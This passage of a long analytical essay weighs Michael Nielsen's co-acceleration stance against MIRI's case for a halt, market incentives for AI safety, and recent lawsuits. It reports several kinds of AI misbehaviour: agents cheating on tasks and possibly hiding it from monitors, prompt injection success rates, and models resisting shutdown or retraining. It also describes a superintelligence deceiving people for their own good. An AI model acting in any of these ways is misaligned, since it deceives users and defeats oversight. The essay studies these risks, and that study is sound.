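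It is also unclear who should judge whether safety is sufficient. AI companies know their systems best, but they profit from a finding that it is. A government might be more impartial, unless it was racing a rival. Scientists may disagree. Nielsen recalls that two leading scientists, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, reached opposite conclusions about climate change because they relied on different simple models. Researchers only began to develop satisfactory models in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models.

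When the evidence is this poor, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Nielsen observes that many decelerationists will not accept superintelligence until someone shows them a concrete path to safety, while many accelerationists will not accept delay until someone shows them a concrete path to doom. He sees a lack of imagination on both sides and thinks neither complaint is decisive. But if development is conditional on sufficient safety, co-accelerationists need a default for when nobody can tell whether safety is sufficient. If the default is to continue until someone proves that it is insufficient, they will in practice behave much like accelerationists, and if the default is to wait until someone proves that it is sufficient, they will behave like decelerationists. Nielsen does not choose a default, and this is the largest gap in his position.

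### How far this differs from deceleration

One commenter on the April 2025 essay found Nielsen's stance similar to that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that turned from working on alignment to trying to stop the race to superintelligence. The stances do resemble each other, since Nielsen advises people in a June 2025 postscript to work on non-market safety, which he says includes "pause or slowdown". He also places coceleration in the same "big tent" as strategies such as pausing and stopping.

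Nielsen is in one respect more pessimistic than people who want to stop only until researchers have solved alignment. He thinks superintelligence could plausibly wipe out humanity even then, because the world outside the system would still be vulnerable. His hope for what comes after a pause sets him apart. A co-accelerationist would use the time to build up protection and would want capability to grow again once there was enough. Co-accelerationists can also hold back some technologies while speeding up others, as differential technological development and d/acc propose. Many decelerationists would agree to that, so the two camps disagree mainly about whether enough protection is a realistic prospect.

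### Just-in-time safety

Nielsen's hope rests largely on the record of just-in-time safety, in which people allow a technology and deal with its dangers as they appear. One of his examples is the refrigerator. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but scientists took decades to understand this. Governments then agreed to the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the first treaties that every member of the United Nations ratified, and manufacturers changed refrigerants again. Nielsen points out that Du Pont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, backed the change. It had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from them.

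Another of Nielsen's examples is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the interview *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology* (Sina, 2025), he said there was a good chance that humanity was still here because of the treaty, and that without it there might be 80 or 100 nuclear powers.

Favorable circumstances contributed to both successes. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough for people to study it, and it could recover. Bomb material is scarce and hard to make. A cheap recipe for ruin would offer none of these advantages, since almost anybody could use it and it could kill before anyone had studied it.

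People have sometimes acted before any harm occurred. Some scientists had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image versions of ordinary molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and drive many species extinct. Nielsen reports that in 2024 many of these scientists published a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. This was precaution rather than just-in-time safety, and it was easier because no large industry depended on the research.

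By April 2025, Nielsen expected just-in-time safety to work well in the short term but found it "much harder to defend" over the medium term. His main worry is that institutions will adapt too slowly. If superintelligence made the discovery of threats ten times faster while governments still took 30 years to agree on a response, the world would go through 300 years' worth of discoveries at the old pace before they agreed.

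That may be too gloomy about technical protections, since AI could help people design a vaccine or a sensor much faster. But AI could not so easily make rival governments trust one another, so protections that need agreement are more likely to fall behind.

Nielsen also considers a sceptic who looks further back. People in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if they had imagined a future in which every individual had 1,000 times as much destructive power. They would have been wrong, because their descendants developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers, but those descendants had thousands of years to do it.

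Nielsen predicts that people who worry about extinction will mostly "keep seeming wrong" in the short term, while AI produces new medicines and institutions fix the early problems. He may be right, but this makes his view hard to test, because a few good years would not show that he is wrong. An accelerationist could fairly ask what evidence would change his mind. The only clear test he mentions is the arrival of superintelligence.

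### How Nielsen's view changed

Until the late 2010s, Nielsen hoped that clever people would solve the problem without him. When he began to think about it in depth, in 2023, his instinct was to stop. Then Catherine Olsson, whom he thanks for her influence on the 2024 essay, prompted him to ask whether someone could expect recipes for ruin and still be an optimist. The essay was his attempt at an answer, and it left him more sympathetic to coceleration, but his instincts did not change much. In March 2025 he told Sina that he still wanted to slow down "very strongly", like a driver who sees what may be a wall ahead, though he had little optimism that the world would do it.

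In his April 2025 essay, Nielsen added the attack on alignment as a goal and, in a postscript, drew a political conclusion. He now asks people whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He admits that building capacity elsewhere is getting harder, because people who build defences will increasingly have to use AI, which will strengthen the companies that sell it.

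In February 2026 Nielsen restated the alignment problem as the question of how civilisation can keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values. On this view, making AI systems behave is one part of a task that never ends, because even a society of machines would have to worry about its own successors. He conceded that nobody is close to a full programme for this. He wants people to work on ideas now because AI disasters could suddenly make unrealistic proposals realistic. That is sensible advice, but it is an uncomfortable conclusion for someone who wanted the protection ready before the disaster.

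### The posthuman and precautionary worlds

Nielsen has also put off a larger choice between two futures. In the posthuman world, people build superintelligence and keep increasing the supply of safety as capability grows. Ordinary humans live alongside many new kinds of mind, which might include AI systems, uploaded minds and enhanced people. Nielsen calls this "a loving plurality of posthumanities", and he told Sina that the phrase is a label for a very broad range of outcomes. In the precautionary world, people slow down radically. They limit superintelligence, synthetic biology, nuclear weapons and other destabilising technologies, while trying to preserve liberal values and abundance.

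Nielsen compares humanity to a motorcyclist approaching a chasm. Braking is the natural response, but a rider who is close and fast enough may do better to try to jump. Nielsen would choose the posthuman world if he felt confident that the organisations trying to build it prioritised safety that markets do not supply, but in 2024 he lacked that confidence. He also wonders whether a precautionary world would stagnate and then fall into ruin.

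He describes the posthuman world at length but barely describes the other, which he admits is a significant shortcoming. He also cannot postpone the choice between them forever. Research into better institutions may suit both worlds, but once a company is ready to build a superintelligence, only one of the two worlds allows the company to build it.

Meanwhile, he says individuals should work on non-market safety, and should not work for organisations trying to build general AI unless those organisations are making major sacrifices for non-market safety now, not just promising to make them later. In 2024 he doubted that any leading company met this condition.

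Nielsen supports the rule with a simple model of hiring. Suppose 10,000 people work sincerely on safety, and the work of 1,000 of them happens to suit AI companies. If the companies hire 300 people, they will choose from that 1,000, while the other 9,000 struggle for money and time. The field drifts towards what companies want, although everyone in it is sincere.

Nielsen's own argument also gives people a reason to work at an AI company. If safety comes from ingenuity, and AI is going to supply most of the world's ingenuity, an AI company may be the best place to produce safety. Nielsen says he briefly half-convinced himself of this, but he held back because he finds it self-evident that people should not work on technologies that others will plausibly use to kill indiscriminately. Applied strictly, though, that principle would also rule out much of biology, given what he says about useful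 and dangerous knowledge.

In 2026 Nielsen illustrated the dilemma with two physicists he admires. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, after it became clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb. He knew that leaving would not stop the project. He later co-founded the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which helped bring about the nuclear treaties. John Wheeler, whose brother died in combat in Italy in 1944, regretted that the bomb had not come sooner. His regret illustrates the accelerationists' point that delay does harm. Nielsen believes Rotblat was right but is not certain.

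### Handing power to machines

Nielsen acknowledges a drawback of the posthuman path. "Humans will cede much power" to AI systems, he writes, and posthumans will gradually take over the supply of safety. He sounded more worried a few months later, in 2025, when he warned that power is hard to take back and that people have already given machines a good deal of it. Trading algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear missiles automatically if its leaders died.

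Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement*, a reply to Nielsen, takes the worry further. It argues that a superintelligence that cared about human welfare would have reason to hide many of its discoveries, because it would know that people could turn them into weapons. It might also have reason to deceive people so that they did not make the same discoveries themselves. If it understood that people want to feel free, it might let them believe they were in charge when they were in effect its pets.

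Co-accelerationists cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it starts from their own premise. If useful knowledge brings dangerous knowledge with it, a machine responsible for safety has to control what people know or what they can do with that knowledge. Nielsen's best answer is that no single system should be responsible for safety. He wants a plural world and warns against making any one technology the arbiter of truth. But he does not show that a plural world would stay plural once some of its members were far more capable than the rest.

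AI leaders argued about a similar question in public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her report drew on unnamed people who knew of the internal discussions and on public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. People who favour handing over more authority compare this to self-driving cars, and say that once the figures show the machine is the safer driver, it makes sense for people to drive far less.

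Other leaders objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his reply, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He thinks people should not trade self-determination for efficiency even if that claim were true, and that the same argument rules out government by AI. He treats automating particular tasks, such as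 driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as a separate matter. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei's view of such automation is "mixed" and that he thinks some uses may have to slow or stop while people adapt to losing jobs.

The leaders' stated positions are close. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same phrase Amodei used about government by AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

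Amodei's distinction between governing and performing tasks is clear at the extremes but much less clear for the supply of safety. Screening DNA orders, watching for cyberattacks and deciding which discoveries are too dangerous to publish are all tasks, but an AI system that did all of them would hold a good part of a government's power without anyone having voted for it. People could also lose control without handing anything over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

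AI research itself is the hardest case for co-accelerationists. Amodei accepts that AI systems that build their own successors may need limits, and he does not expect it to be safe for Anthropic's model, Claude, to build successive leading models entirely on its own. The Straits Times points out that he did not say where the line should be. It also reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that the company told investors each new version directly speeds up work on the next. Nielsen's condition requires somebody to hold capability back when safety falls short. If machines come to set the pace of AI research, people may discover that safety is insufficient when it is too late to do anything about it.

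## The case for slowing down or stopping first

Nielsen would let companies build capability as long as safety stays sufficient. Decelerationists believe that safety is already insufficient and will remain so while companies keep building, so they want companies to stop first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the starkest case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that building superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, drafts a treaty to prevent this.

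The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 makes a looser demand. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do it safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues put the number of signatories in the tens of thousands. Even if scientists had made superintelligence safe, the signatories would still want the public to agree to it, which Nielsen's sufficiency condition does not require.

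### Why safety might not catch up

MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues that an AI system could come out of training with goals that match its developers' wishes only under training conditions. Engineers design a training process that adjusts an enormous number of internal settings until the system's behaviour scores well, but they do not write its goals directly and cannot read them off those settings. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food that served them well until they invented junk food.

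Wrong aims matter most in a system that can pursue them for a long time. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, but it keeps playing to win. MIRI expects companies to build similar persistence into AI, because customers want systems that finish long and difficult jobs. Switching off or retraining such a system would prevent it from reaching its goal, so it would have a reason to stop people from doing either, even if it did not fear death or hate anyone.

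Developers normally find faults by testing, but a system too weak to take over may behave well only because misbehaving would fail. MIRI compares such tests to judging a candidate for a powerful post by how they use power in a board game when they know people are watching. Giving the system real power would reveal how it behaves, but if its developers have misjudged it, nobody gets a second attempt.

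MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would work, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from one that would kill everyone. This is the decelerationists' best argument against co-acceleration. Nielsen hopes people can produce more safety if they set out to, but to do that they have to be able to recognise safety, as aircraft makers could because unsafe jets crashed.

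MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Most AI researchers are less pessimistic. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

The argument supports a serious chance of disaster better than it supports a figure like 90%. The comparison with evolution shows that training can miss its target, but not how often or how badly. Unlike evolution, developers can study a system and retrain it. The claim that there will be only one attempt assumes that AI systems will gain the means to take over fairly suddenly. If they gain it gradually, people may see failed attempts and learn from them. MIRI answers that early attempts will be so clumsy that some observers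 will wrongly dismiss the danger.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than people accept in the nuclear industry or any other field. That is a strong reason to change course, although anyone who proposes a halt also has to weigh the dangers of waiting.

### What the draft agreement would halt

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft moratorium before the book was published. Scher and colleagues work out the idea of a global cap in much more detail. In their proposal, the United States and China would lead, as the main centres of advanced AI, and other countries would join them. All would limit the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can confidently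 predict what a system will be able to do before training it.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training, and the agreement's technical body may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and safety evaluations |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban |

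These limits are well below what companies already use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies could keep running their existing models under supervision, and could keep developing specialised systems for work such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

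The agreement would also ban or control research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but a cap on computation would become ineffective without these restrictions. The computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. The largest group of chips that could escape monitoring, equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the trend continued for two more years, the same chips could produce an equally capable system in under three months.

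### How countries would check on one another

Inspectors would mostly watch the chips, because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a monitored facility. Inspectors could then use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. They could enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers and tracking where they worked. Whistleblowers would have a right to asylum.

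Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Another weakness of their agreement is its inspection rule. A country that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection at short notice, but the agreement's Executive Council must approve the request unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites. If any country kept building, including one that had never joined, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities.

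Part of the draft is also harder to defend now that Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If people can use existing models to advance AI research, allowing those models to run leaves a gap that inspectors could close only by monitoring what people use AI for.

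### When the halt would end

The agreement has no end date, though its members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. They think this could take decades, although even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

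The United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the limits, so the halt would continue whenever they could not tell whether safety was sufficient. Nielsen does not say what should happen in that case, so the decelerationists have the clearer position on it.

But the argument for a halt also makes the halt hard to end. If good behaviour in weak systems reveals little about strong ones, years of success with weak systems cannot show that a strong one will be safe. MIRI hopes researchers may one day develop a theory that predicts how a system's behaviour will change once it has real power, but says people could fully test such a theory only once. A halt would therefore leave people better prepared for the critical attempt without removing the need to make it.

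### Where co-accelerationists agree and where they stop

Nielsen shares much of this diagnosis, including the expectation that superintelligence will turn out badly by default. He also accepts that some dangers may leave no choice but to stop. He writes that if there were a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. He finds that example implausible, but thinks self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop could pose the same problem.

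Nielsen rejects the decelerationists' pessimism about anything except stopping. He thinks optimists make the future because they have the vision and drive to act, and he quotes von Neumann's remark that it would be unreasonable to ask in advance for a complete recipe for surviving technology. MIRI is not quite so pessimistic, since it expects that safe ways of building superintelligence exist in principle. It also wants to use a halt to make critical infrastructure more resilient, which is the kind of work Nielsen recommends. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI capability should keep growing while that work is done.

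Nielsen is also more reluctant to give up the benefits of AI. He imagines an end to hunger, unnecessary illness and age-related decline. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would forgo some benefits. Specialised medical systems could still provide some of these, but nobody knows how many cures would need more general AI.

He also worries about the institutions that would enforce a halt, because watching people gives the watchers power over them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement, but they see more danger in a race that might leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence.

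### Whether co-acceleration licenses the race

Decelerationists can reply that co-acceleration in practice gives companies permission to race, because a company can promise to develop safety and capability together without naming a point at which it would stop. Companies profit from capability immediately, while the safety that should accompany it may come late or not at all. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence and admitted that its existing methods would not be enough. MIRI recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after a wave of resignations.

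Scher and colleagues also argue against building defences now and pausing later if those defences prove too weak. AI may make some weapons cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while, for example if AI can break into power grids before anyone has used it to secure them. A late pause would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to control how people run existing dangerous systems as well as what they train, and there would be more chips in more places.

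This is a good reply to any co-accelerationist who names no stopping point. Nielsen would like governance to set the market's timetable but proposes no mechanism for it, while the draft agreement contains one. The decelerationists' weakness is that no government has adopted their mechanism, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. Unless governments adopt a halt, the race continues under this approach too. Protections that people build in the meantime would still be useful if governments never agreed to stop.

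### The camp in late 2026

By late 2026 the decelerationists had gained public support but had not achieved a halt. MIRI pointed to a series of rogue AI incidents, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and calls by AI chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, from Boston 25 News, reports that some of the executives wanted to give safety measures a chance to catch up. Their position is closer to Nielsen's condition than to MIRI's ban.

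MIRI had also become more open to reaching a ban gradually. Its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, advises against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. In MIRI's 2026 summary, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

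On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They want the court to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Existing chatbots would stay available, and Tom's Guide notes in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* that the filing itself changes nothing for users.

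Such an order would be much narrower than MIRI's agreement, and difficult to obey. It would limit capability, which companies cannot reliably predict, so a company might not discover that it had broken the order until after it had trained a model. It would also bind only five American companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

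State governments have asked for less. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight other states sued the company, seeking among other things to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. These states would make capability conditional on safety, as co-accelerationists propose, and have a judge decide whether OpenAI had met the condition.

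## Does the market supply enough safety?

The states that sued OpenAI assume that a company will not make its models safe enough until somebody compels it to. Co-accelerationists believe much the same about the whole industry, but their view combines two claims. The first, that markets do not reward non-market safety, is true by definition. The second, that society has too little of it, needs evidence, because governments, charities and professional norms also supply safety. An accelerationist can accept the first claim and still reply that these other sources already supply enough.

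The part that is true by definition is easy to overstate, because it concerns only what markets reward. A company's leaders may still pay for a protection out of conviction, even though it loses them money. So we need to find out how much of the safety that AI needs is the kind markets reward, how much companies supply anyway, and how much other people add.

### When the buyer can see the danger

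Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when harm comes quickly, is visible, and falls on the buyer. The best example is aviation, where airlines could see for themselves after the de Havilland Comet crashes that unsafe jets were bad for business. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold over the last 50 years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. He wanted rear-facing seats, which are very slightly safer, but said airlines won't fit them because passengers hate them. Nielsen tells this story to show how little is left to fix, but it also shows that a market stops supplying safety once customers stop wanting it.

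Nielsen later corrected part of the Comet story. In February 2026 he wrote that cracks had spread from the corners of the aircraft's square windows and that the industry solved the problem by rounding them. A reader, Soren Bjornstad, told him this was a myth that grew out of a widespread misreading of the accident report. In March Nielsen added a note that the square windows were not the problem, although de Havilland did strengthen the cabin, the windows and other openings against metal fatigue.

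His main point still holds after the correction, since airlines could stop buying the Comet without knowing what was wrong with it. But engineers could not repair the fault without an investigation that found the real cause, and the long life of the window myth shows how easily people settle on a wrong one. Airlines also work under strict safety rules, and Nielsen allows that markets often reach this standard with "a regulatory assist". Markets, investigators and regulators therefore produced the 50-fold fall together, and nobody can say how far markets would have got alone.

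### When the harm falls elsewhere or comes late

The refrigerator market supplied one kind of safety but not another. When manufacturers replaced ammonia with CFCs, they removed a danger to the owner and created one to the ozone layer. A family choosing a refrigerator had a strong reason to avoid the first danger but almost none to avoid the second, because one refrigerator made no noticeable difference to the ozone layer and everyone on Earth shared the damage. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs under the Montreal Protocol turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

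Commercial interest also helped the protocol. Du Pont stood to profit from the substitutes and supported it, and Nielsen wonders whether every country would have ratified it if the company had fought it. An accelerationist can fairly add that somebody had to invent the substitutes before governments could require them.

Economists call harm to third parties an externality, but Nielsen thinks the term leaves out some of the harms that markets fail to prevent. Cigarettes and asbestos, for example, harmed many of the people who bought them, and those markets failed because the harm took decades to appear and was hard to trace to one purchase. He also includes harms that are hard to measure, that spread thinly over a whole population, or that damage norms nobody owns.

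Nielsen expects advanced AI to combine several of these problems. Its dangerous abilities may go unnoticed in a model for a long time, they may result from many companies' progress, and they will also be useful. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun out of DeepMind, will take credit for new medicines. Nielsen doubts that such a company would accept responsibility if somebody used another firm's model, built on its know-how, to design a prion, a misfolded protein that can cause fatal brain disease. He also points out that sales of fairly harmless systems pay for the development of later ones. A customer who can tell whether this year's chatbot is worth the subscription still can't judge the model that the subscription will help pay for in five years.

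All this is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. It gives good reason to expect markets to fail to prevent the worst harms, but how badly they fail depends on how much a company stands to lose.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Its expected value to society is $1 trillion divided by 10,000, or $100 million, which is $50 million more than it costs. Now suppose a company worth $200 billion must decide whether to pay for it. The owners can lose no more than the company is worth, however great the damage, so the measure is worth at most $200 billion divided by 10,000, or $20 million, to them. They decline to pay for it because it costs more than that.

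The owners and their staff do not want to die either, but counting their own lives does not make the measure worth its cost to them. If the catastrophe would kill all 5,000 people at the company, and they value their lives at $10 million each, the measure is worth another $5 million to them. That brings the total to $25 million, which is half the cost.

A richer company has more to lose. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* links to a report that OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The table leaves out the value of the staff's own lives.

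| Value of the company | Size of the catastrophe | Value of the measure to society | Value to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $1 trillion | $100 million | $20 million |
| $500 billion | $1 trillion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $1.25 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1.25 trillion | $10 trillion | $1 billion | $125 million |

If the company is worth $500 billion, its owners break even on the measure. If it is worth $1.25 trillion, their interest matches society's, and they buy it. This supports the accelerationists, because the most valuable AI companies have reason to prevent disasters that a start-up would ignore. But the owners' interest falls short of society's again when a catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the same owners would refuse a $500 million measure, even though it would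 be worth $1 billion to society.

These figures also assume that the company is certain to pay for the damage. If there were only one chance in five that anyone could trace the catastrophe to the company, the measure in the third row would be worth $20 million to the owners, and they would decline it, as the smaller company did. The owners might also doubt the risk. Nobody can measure a fall of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of something that has never happened, and people who profit from a product tend to be slower than others to see its dangers. The example shows why sensible owners might refuse a worthwhile protection, but finding out how often they do so requires evidence from real companies.

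### Chatbots and their customers

The history of chatbots is the best evidence for the accelerationists. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users quickly taught it to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks the embarrassment encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop methods that suppress such behaviour, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Microsoft was embarrassed again when the first version of Bing Chat threatened its users. These failures were public and immediate and hurt the company that sold the product, so it is no surprise that later chatbots behaved better.

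Companies have since moved beyond teaching models to refuse. Ryan reports that Anthropic advises against a model simply refusing to discuss suicide with a user in crisis, because a refusal neither offers support nor directs the person to human help. Anthropic also recommends measuring how often models refuse harmless requests. Customers have an interest in both practices.

But a market supplies the kind of safety that buyers want, and some buyers want less of it. Nielsen notes that xAI, Elon Musk's company, also uses RLHF and content filters on its model Grok but tunes them differently, perhaps to attract users who like to think of themselves as edgier.

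Harm has also led to lawsuits. Character.AI, an AI companion service, faced suits over the deaths of underage users. Tech Policy Press reports that OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits in addition to those from the states, and that the states' complaints allege ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". These cases are what accelerationists would predict. The victims were users, their families could name the product, and the companies now have a financial reason to change it.

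The lawsuits also show how late this kind of correction comes, and how little money may be left to pay for the harm. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, had declared bankruptcy, and in December the company announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but a company cannot pay damages with money it no longer has. And if the harm had been an epidemic, most of the victims would never have used the product.

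### Agents that cheat

Buyers should want AI agents that don't cheat, because an agent that, for example, finds a hidden answer key or fakes a result has not done the work they paid for. Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up, launched a public tracker of such behaviour in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

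A second test, CheatBench, comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports scores of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok, where lower is better. The two tests use different tasks, so their percentages are not comparable, but on both tests Claude does well and Grok and at least one Gemini model do badly.

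The low scores show that companies can train agents to cheat rarely, but the high scores show that a company can still release a model without doing so. One likely reason is that customers could not see the difference. Most public figures on model safety come from the developers' own tests, and customers are satisfied when an agent fakes a result well. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that publishing the comparison will start a "race to the top". If it does, an inexpensive measurement will have exposed a hidden fault, and ordinary competition can push companies to fix it. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, so in this case a private company supplied the measurement.

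Even the lowest cheating rates are a concern. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. An agent that had 100 such chances daily and cheated on 0.8% of them would cheat about five or six times a week. Gray Swan explains that developers reward a model for passing a check, and the model learns to pass it without doing the task. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, warns that the same kind of training may teach models to hide their cheating from monitors. A customer could not then tell from a falling cheating rate whether the model had become more honest or better at hiding its cheating.

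The tracker also covers risks to other people. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which did best, and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. The victim is often the customer, so companies have reason to improve. They have less reason to worry about chemical and biological misuse, whose victims are mostly strangers. Gray Swan found that safeguards against such misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

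### Which safety research companies publish

If commercial interest shapes safety work, we would expect companies to mostly study the kinds that help them sell their products. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them by topic. They found the papers by searching the companies' websites and a preprint server.

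Thirty-one papers were about better ways to use human feedback, the topic that includes RLHF. Nineteen were about interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings. Ten were about robustness, or performing reliably on unusual or hostile inputs, and nine were about tests for dangerous properties. The remaining seven topics had 11 papers between them.

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. They expected three topics to stay neglected:

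- **Safety by design** (two papers) looks for new kinds of AI system whose safety people could establish in advance, for instance by mathematical proof. It is a long-term bet that would do little for current products.
- **Model organisms of misalignment** (one paper) are simple models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous, so that they can test safety methods on them.
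- **Multi-agent safety** (no papers) studies what goes wrong when AI systems interact. When several companies' systems cause a failure together, it may be unclear whom to blame.

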